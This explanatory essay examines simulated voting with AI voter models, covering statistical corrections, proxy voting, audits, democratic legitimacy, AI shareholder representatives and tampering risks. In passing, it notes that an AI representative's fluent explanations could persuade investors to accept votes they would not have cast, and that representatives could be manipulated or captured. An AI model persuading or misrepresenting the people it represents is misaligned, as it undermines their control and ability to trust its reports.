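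*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tested the weighted correction on 68 questions from the Twin-2K-500 data and 133 from a large 2024 American political survey. The correction reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% on the first set and 1.5% on the second. With λ fixed at 1, it would have done no better than a plain poll on 58 of the 68 questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the 2024 presidential vote from demographic facts and party registration, it gave nearly the same answer for everybody. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may discourage models from expressing partisan preferences.

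The correction is far better at removing bias than at reducing the number of interviews needed. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had small language models estimate Americans' average calorie intake, how people compared their standard of living with their parents', and their opinion of the Supreme Court's impartiality. Simulation alone missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting with 100 human answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%, but those answers alone would have been almost as precise, since adding the predictions improved precision by no more than 14 extra respondents would have. Krsteski and colleagues also found that an organiser with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for fine-tuning the model.

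Two conditions matter in practice. The polled people must come from the same population as the simulated ones. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the predictions cancel out only if their average is the same in both groups. As in any test of a voter model, the models must also be checked against answers they were not trained on. When the same few answers are needed for both training and checking, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) provides a valid way to reuse them, with more precise estimates than setting some aside for training.

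### Getting a ranking from few real answers

A yes/no poll is simple, but ranking 100 proposals seems to demand too much of real voters. Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, show that it need not. Their method picks a random participant and two random proposals, asks which is better, gives the winner a point, and repeats. A proposal's chance of winning such a comparison rises in step with its Borda score, so the points gradually reproduce the Borda ranking. With *m* proposals, an allowed error ε and a failure probability δ, the total number of comparisons grows as

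(m/ε²) · ln(m/δ)

An error of ε means that changing at most a fraction ε of the true comparisons involving each proposal could have produced the ranking. If there are as many participants as proposals, each person's work grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

A test of this method used data from Finland, where 308 people had ranked ideas for reforming the law on off-road traffic. The ideas covered 41 topics, with 2 to 15 ideas each. If the trend held for 100 ideas and 1,000 people, each person would make about 19 comparisons for an error of 5%, or 8 for an error of 10%. A more complex version of the method finds an approximate majority winner, an idea that beats or nearly beats almost every other one head to head. An exact majority winner existed in 38 of the 41 topics, so cycles were rarely an obstacle.

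On these numbers, a voter who answers 100 comparisons once, to train a model, has answered fewer questions than a direct voter by the sixth decision of that size. For a single decision, direct voting takes less effort and involves no model error. For the food charity, with 300 recipients and 23 participants, the Finnish trend implies more than 1,000 comparisons per person for every donation, even with an error of 10%. This estimate extrapolates from a trend measured on at most 15 ideas, but simulation would still save effort if the estimate were much too high.

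### Letting absent voters follow a nearby one

Another remedy for low turnout is proxy voting, in which people who do not vote pass their voting weight to someone who does. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) analyses the case where every absent voter is represented by the active voter with the nearest opinion.

Suppose volunteers' preferred limits on a driver's journey are spread evenly from 0 to 20 miles, so the median is 10. Only three people vote, for limits of 2, 4 and 11 miles, so the median vote is 4. With proxies, the first voter represents everyone below 3 miles, the second everyone from 3 to 7.5, and the third everyone above that. Their weights are 15%, 22.5% and 62.5%, and the weighted median is 11.

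This works for any spread of opinions along a line. Everyone above the population's median follows either the active voter closest to the median or someone higher, so that voter and the active voters above it together hold at least half the weight. The same is true below the median. The weighted median is therefore always the active voter closest to the population's median, and proxies can never make the result worse. If 100 active voters are drawn at random in the example, the typical error is about 1 mile without proxies and 0.14 miles with them. In general, with n active voters, the expected squared error shrinks with 1/n² instead of 1/n, which Cohensius and colleagues prove for symmetric distributions and observe in simulations of others. Skewed turnout also does little damage as long as somebody near the middle votes.

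*Representative Proxy Voting* (Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2020) adds that when candidates also lie on a line, fairly few well-placed proxies are enough to bring the result close to that of a direct vote.

Proxies are riskier when people vote on many separate yes/no issues. In Cohensius and colleagues' model, nearly all absent voters on the majority's side choose the same person, the one who agrees with the majority most often, and that person decides every issue. This can still be more accurate than a majority vote among a handful of active voters, but a majority vote among a large sample would do better. Preferences were less extreme in real data on French presidential candidates, sushi and university courses. Several good representatives shared the voting weight, and proxy voting was more accurate except in very small samples of the French data.

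A human proxy reads the actual proposal and can react to a fact that no voter model includes. But proxy voting needs some people to vote every time, and absent voters have to find the person whose views are closest to theirs. The answers collected for training voter models could help them find that person.

### Where simulation has the advantage

Some decisions, like those of the car and the food charity, must be made too quickly or too often for a poll. The realistic alternatives are then a fixed formula or an employee's judgment, and a simulation only has to be more accurate than those.

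Simulation also helps when there are many alternatives, since a model can rank 300 recipients as easily as three. It helps too when turnout is low and skewed. In the night bus example, the models that are right 80% of the time on both sides give the correct result, but the election with uneven turnout does not. The city could also count the real votes and use those models only for residents who stayed at home, which gives 52.7%. The one-sided models fail in both versions, and the models could well be one-sided if likely non-voters also skipped the questionnaires.

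Predictions also help more when the organiser can question very few people, as happened in the Brazilian experiment with a sample of 13. For a single yes/no decision, when there is a week to run a poll, the accuracy of a poll of 400 is hard to improve on. Simulated votes would be more accurate only if the models' net error stayed below 2.5 points, and the city would need a poll to check that.

### Auditing against real votes

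An organiser who relies on simulated votes can check them by regularly putting a random sample of the system's real decisions to voters. The voters should answer before they see the system's recommendation, which might sway them.

The audit should count errors in each direction separately. If the city polls 400 residents about the bus, it can expect the one-sided models to misclassify about 55 supporters as opponents and 27 opponents as supporters. The difference of 28 people is seven percentage points, about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. With 100 residents, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the city could easily miss the problem.

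A small electorate can combine its audits over time. If each of the food charity's 23 participants compared the two leading recipients for one real donation every working day, the charity would have 460 answers in four weeks. That would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, but not to show whether any particular donation went to the right recipient.

Audit answers are scarce, so it helps to collect them where the models are weakest. Ye and Yoganarasimhan derive a rule that makes the number of human answers to each question proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after making the best use of the predictions. If questions about donating meat leave four times as much variance as questions about donating bread, they get twice as many answers. In two surveys, allocating answers this way and applying the weighted correction reduced squared error by 11.4% and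 10.5%, mostly because of the allocation. Raw accuracy would have been a poor guide, since one group of questions ranked fourth of 14 for accuracy even though its predictions were almost useless because they matched the average answer and not individuals' answers.

The difficulty of each question barely changed when the same people answered it again, with a correlation of 0.99 between rounds. Past audits can therefore show which questions to check next, as long as the questions stay the same. In a working system the questions often change, and two kinds of drift can make a model inaccurate even if it passed its first test.

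Simulated votes can become less accurate when people's preferences change. If fuel prices double, volunteers may care more about distance than they did when they answered the questionnaire, but their models will still reflect their old preferences. Accuracy can also fall when the mix of cases changes, even if nobody's preferences do. Suppose the charity's models are right 95% of the time about common food and 70% about uncommon food. If uncommon food grows from 10% of donations to 40%, overall accuracy drops from 92.5% to 85%.

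Repeating some of the original training questions helps to show whether people's views have changed or the models are missing something. If people now answer differently, by more than their usual inconsistency, the models need retraining on new answers. If people answer as before but the models fail on recent donations, the features probably leave out something that has started to matter. Until the models are repaired, the organiser can use the average error from the latest audit to correct the results, but only for the kind of decision on which that error was measured. Systems built on a language model need a new audit whenever the developer updates it, since one update can shift every simulated vote.

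## Does a simulated vote carry democratic authority?

Suppose a city can predict without error how every resident would vote on starting a night bus. It skips the vote, announces that 55% would have said yes, and starts the service. Opponents can still complain that nobody asked them, even though a real vote with full turnout would have given the same result.

Whether that complaint matters depends on why democracy is worth having. As Lechterman explains in *The Perfect Politician*, instrumentalists value democracy for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for human rights. On their view, we would lose nothing by using a method that achieved the same results with fewer resources. Other philosophers think democracy also has value apart from its results, because equal votes express people's equal status or because citizens govern themselves.

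### What a perfect prediction leaves out

Voting, like signing a contract, is an act by which a person uses a power that belongs to them. A bank may know that a customer would accept a loan, but the customer owes nothing until they sign. Similarly, a prediction of someone's vote supplies the same information as the vote, but the person has not used their power to vote.

Consent to the outcome can't fully explain a vote's authority, because the 45% who vote against the bus never agree to it and still have to help pay for it. But they control their own votes on the same terms as everyone else, which gives them a reason to accept a result they dislike. In a simulated vote, their views still count equally, but they no longer control how their votes are cast.

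Some philosophers argue that people would feel alienated from policies that did not come from their own agency, even if the policies served their interests. Lechterman finds it unclear how much weight this deserves, since many people might trade some agency for much less injustice. He also imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that follows its own judgment about the common good. The argument from equal status may not rule it out, because the algocrat would not live among people as their social superior. This defence does not apply to virtual democracy, because the people who run the voter models belong to the same society as the voters and have power over the result that the voters lack.

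Taking part also changes what people want. Aristotle saw democracy as a form of self-actualisation, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) builds on this to argue that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate. If they start to believe an AI system's account of their views, they may lose their own convictions. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) warns that AI could also make citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent while eroding the deliberation that gives them legitimacy.

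This makes a perfect prediction ambiguous. The city's models could predict how residents would vote today, or how they would vote after a month-long campaign that never takes place. If the campaign would have reduced support from 55% to 48%, both predictions could be perfectly accurate yet give opposite results.

Finally, voters need someone to hold responsible. A councillor who backs a failed bus service has to defend the decision and may lose the next election, but a voter model faces no such consequences. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun thinks we should not rule out in advance giving AI systems voting power, and asks what conditions that would have to meet. One objection he considers is that political legitimacy requires accountability, which gives people the right to have decisions justified to them and to revoke the decision-maker's power.

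### Most decisions involve no vote at all

These arguments compare a simulated vote with a real one, but often there would be no real vote. Before the food charity's experiment, dispatchers chose the recipients without a vote. AI Frontiers points out that most parents have no time to read the texts their children's schools assign, let alone influence the choice. People in complex societies already leave most such decisions to institutions.

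The reply works well for decisions like the charity's, where a simulated vote gives people more influence than they had. It works less well for replacing elections. An official's authority usually traces back to a real vote, and voters can remove the politicians who appointed the official. If an elected council uses simulated votes to choose bus routes, residents can still vote the council out, but they lose that power if simulated votes also choose the council.

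Lechterman makes a similar point about Hidalgo's augmented democracy, in which citizens' software agents could replace politicians. Besides processing preferences, politicians negotiate, seek expert advice and exercise judgment. Because they compete for votes, they are also in principle accountable to all their constituents equally.

### AI representatives for shareholders

Company shareholders offer a test of the comparison with intermediaries. Many people own shares through a mutual fund, which pools their money, and the fund's manager usually votes on their behalf at company meetings. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor a language-model representative instead. They compare it with three other arrangements:

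| Who decides | What investors do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund manager | Nothing | Cheap | Knows little about investors' individual views |
| Investors, through pass-through voting | Choose a ready-made voting policy | More direct control | Few take part, and each policy bundles many issues |
| Investor assembly | About 150 randomly selected investors discuss guidelines | Informed discussion | Nearly everyone else is left out |
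| AI representatives | Answer questions and correct their representative | Personal and cheap | May misrepresent people or discourage them from taking part |

An investor might support climate proposals in general but make an exception for the industry they work in. A ready-made policy may not allow for that exception, but a representative could learn about it from an interview or a written explanation.

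In the proposed system, an investor's weight *v* is their share of the money in the fund. The representative estimates the probability π that the investor would support a proposal, and the fund's estimated support is the sum of *v* × π over all investors. Suppose three investors hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45:

0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 63%

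Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no first, which lowers support to 40%. As in the earlier example of votes divided by probability, the two methods favour opposite results, so whoever chooses the method may also decide the result until the predictions are perfect.

The representative would tell its investor how it voted and why, and the investor could correct it or update their own views. This could restore some accountability, but a fluent explanation may also persuade an investor to accept a vote they would not have cast. Fulay and colleagues recognise this danger and list the design of explanations as a subject for research.

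They also suggest that future representatives could predict how investors would vote if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. These votes might be better informed than people's quick answers, but they would give investors less control. An investor who objects to such a vote cannot easily prove the representative wrong, because the objection may only show that the investor has not studied the proposal. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that reflection always improves people's views, citing a philosopher whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. Designers would also have to decide whether to simulate people thinking alone or in groups, and for how long.

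Fulay and colleagues argue that representatives could give small investors more influence, since few of them vote now, even if the same technology would weaken citizens elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but their paper is a proposal and research agenda and doesn't test it experimentally. They call the representatives "incorruptible" at the start but later warn that someone could manipulate or capture them. Shareholder voting is also an easier case than politics. Investors choose to buy into a fund and can sell, and their voting power depends on how much they own, so nobody expects the system to treat them as political equals.

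### Standing instructions and their limits

American companies and fund managers already let shareholders authorise votes in advance. Vanguard lets investors choose a policy that determines how their portion of a fund votes. Only 2% of eligible investors joined its pilot, but Vanguard (2026) reports that participation has since grown more than sixfold, to over half a million people.

ExxonMobil goes further by letting shareholders sign up once to have their shares vote automatically with the board's recommendations at every meeting. Proxy rules usually limit such authority to a single meeting, but according to Mondaq, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, confirmed that the programme would not break them. Shareholders can leave at any time at no cost, and the company sends them annual reminders. They can also override the instruction by casting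 their own vote, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*. Tesla has since obtained similar approval for its own programme, according to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026).

Exxon's programme lets shareholders authorise standing votes, override them and leave the programme, but the only standing option is to vote with the board. The New York City Comptroller's Office proposed adding independent options, but the proposal won 23.5% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). A system can therefore let people decide freely whether to delegate their votes but give them little choice about how the delegated votes are cast.

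The rules for fund managers are also loosening. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes new guidance that lets managers of index funds and other passive strategies stop voting, abstain, pass the choice on to investors, or use mirror voting, which copies other shareholders' votes. SEC chair Paul Atkins said managers remain responsible for voting decisions even when they use advisory firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A similar rule for simulated votes would give investors someone to hold accountable.

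AI already plays a different role in shareholder voting. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) describes an in-house platform that JPMorgan's asset managers planned to use for analysing data from 3,000 company meetings. The platform helps managers decide how to vote, but nothing in the description suggests that it models individual investors.

### Inspecting, overriding and withdrawing

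If people can authorise a friend or fund manager to vote for them, they can presumably authorise a model. AI Frontiers suggests that an AI proxy should consult its owner when it is unsure, and that each person should decide how often to be asked. But authorisation covers only the people who give it, so a city that models residents from public records without their agreement cannot claim that they authorised the model to vote for them.

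Even willing voters can check only a small share of what their models do. Suppose a food charity volunteer's model makes 100 choices a day and gets one in ten wrong. A volunteer who checks two choices a day will find about one mistake every five days, of the roughly 50 the model makes in that time. Few may check even that much, judging by how rarely Habermolt's users revised their agents' opinions. An override also needs time to take effect. Delaying a decision about a bus route by a week would do no harm, but donated milk would spoil in that time.

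If a system averages *N* voters' weights into one summary, the operator can withdraw the vote of a person with weights β by computing (*N*β̄ − β) / (*N* − 1), where β̄ is the old average. Removing one person's answers from a fine-tuned language model is much harder and may require retraining the model. Participants also need to know whether leaving a project withdraws their vote. In the food charity's replay, leaving did not withdraw it.

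Leaving protects an individual's control but does little to change the system. If the people who distrust it most withdraw, the simulated votes of those who remain will favor it more strongly. Voters therefore also need a collective way to change the rules or shut the system down, and it should not depend on the voter models.

### Who chooses the electorate, the questions and the rule?

Even perfect models cannot settle whose votes to simulate. Baum divides the choices that designers must make into three groups:

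- **Standing:** whose views count?
- **Measurement:** how does the system find out what those people think?
- **Aggregation:** how does it combine their views?

A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers takes account of their preferences but not those of the people who breathe its pollution. Baum cites a study in which the way a car drove changed its energy use per mile by up to 13%, which would be a large amount of energy across all the world's cars. Voting-age rules exclude children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Future generations cannot answer questions, so someone would have to speak for them.

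Even for one person, the way a system measures preferences can change the result. Suppose an environmentalist likes to drive fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks how she thinks she should drive will save energy. A designer could claim that either car follows her real views. Designers of virtual democracy face the same problem when they choose the features and the questions. They make these choices before there is a model whose accuracy can be judged.

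Baum argues that a simulated vote cannot decide its own electorate or voting rule, because someone has to choose both first. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid ethical choices by handing them over to society. This weakens the claim that virtual democracy is neutral, but every democracy has the same problem, since no country held its first election under rules that its voters had already approved. Existing democracies can offer a way to challenge and revise those rules later, and a virtual democracy would need one too.

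Bachmann and colleagues propose making more of these choices collectively. The first is whether to use an AI system for a task at all. Stakeholders could agree on conditions in advance, such as a minimum accuracy, and allow the system to run only if it meets them. Suppose five people want minimums of 80%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 99%. The median is 90%, and it would stay there if the first person exaggerated and asked for 0%, whereas the average would drop from 88.8% to 72.8%.

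Voting weights are harder to settle because there are good reasons for both equal and unequal ones. Equal weights express equal status, which suits a city's residents. But an AI system can affect some people far more than others, so Bachmann and colleagues doubt that it should always treat everyone's input alike. They add that a system can satisfy a formal rule of equal treatment by ignoring everybody. They suggest letting a deliberative council with expert advisers settle the weights. The food charity's participants chose their own weights, but the charity and the researchers still decided whom to invite.

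Another of their standards is participation, which means nobody should get a worse result by giving their views than by staying silent. Virtual democracy makes this unusually easy to test, because the organiser can rerun past decisions without one person's model and count how often that person's preferred option does better. This tests only the voting rule, because it assumes that the model represents the person correctly.

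### The loss of the secret ballot

A secret ballot protects people from bribery and threats because nobody can verify how they voted. It also records only their answers to the questions on the ballot, whereas a voter model can predict their answers to questions they never agreed to consider. An employer could learn little about politics from the charity's models, but a language-model representative trained on long interviews might predict whether an employee would vote for a union. An operator can also copy a person's model, and the copy may remain after that person withdraws.

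Access to everyone's models gives the operator an advantage before the vote begins. The city could privately test 100 descriptions of the night bus, find the one that wins the most support, and use only that one in the simulated vote. Pollsters can test wordings too, but they must pay for each interview, and the people they interview know they are being polled.

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) describes how people could interfere with each part of such a system. Designers could admit only their allies, ask loaded questions, or group voters in a way that favours one side. Outsiders could deceive the designers or feed the system misleading data. Baum also argues that deciding which influence is acceptable requires an ethical standard from outside the vote, since the vote may already reflect the manipulation.

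An operator could also alter the models. In a city of 100,000 people who support the bus by 55% to 45%, changing 5,001 predicted votes would reverse the result. Residents would have no ballots to compare with the count. If the unaltered predictions are all correct, an outside auditor who asks 100 random residents how they would vote has a 99% chance of finding at least one altered vote.

When models are imperfect, tampering can be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. If the models are right 80% of the time for both supporters and opponents, and predicted support is 53%, altering just over 3% of the votes is enough to defeat the bus proposal. Among 400 residents, an auditor would expect about 80 wrong predictions without tampering and about 88 with it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The auditor would do better to check whether the software and stored models have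 changed since the last approved version.

If each model stayed on its owner's device and only encrypted votes were sent to the count, an operator would find it harder to query or alter the models. A spouse or employer could still demand to see the screen. The right to inspect one's own model makes this worse, because people can use it to prove how they voted. Letting people change their votes later in private would help, but only when the decision can wait.

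### Would people accept it?

Public acceptance is distinct from authority, since people may accept an unfair system or reject a fair one. But a decision is hard to carry out if the losing side refuses to recognise it. An opinion article in The Fulcrum warns that letting AI agents cast votes for their users could reduce the legitimacy of elections, even though supporters expect it to make the electorate more representative.

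There is little evidence on what people think. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The survey predates today's chatbots and asked about replacing politicians, not about having a model of oneself vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* notes that AI candidates and similar projects in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan got more attention from the media than from voters.

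Vanguard's half a million participants show that many people will delegate their votes when they can choose a policy, but those policies do not predict anyone's individual views. The food charity's system was closer to virtual democracy, and its participants liked it partly because a person would make the final choice. Neither group had to accept an important, unwelcome decision based only on simulated votes. An experiment could test whether people would accept one by giving them all the same unwelcome decision and telling each person, at random, that it came from an official, a real vote or a simulated vote.
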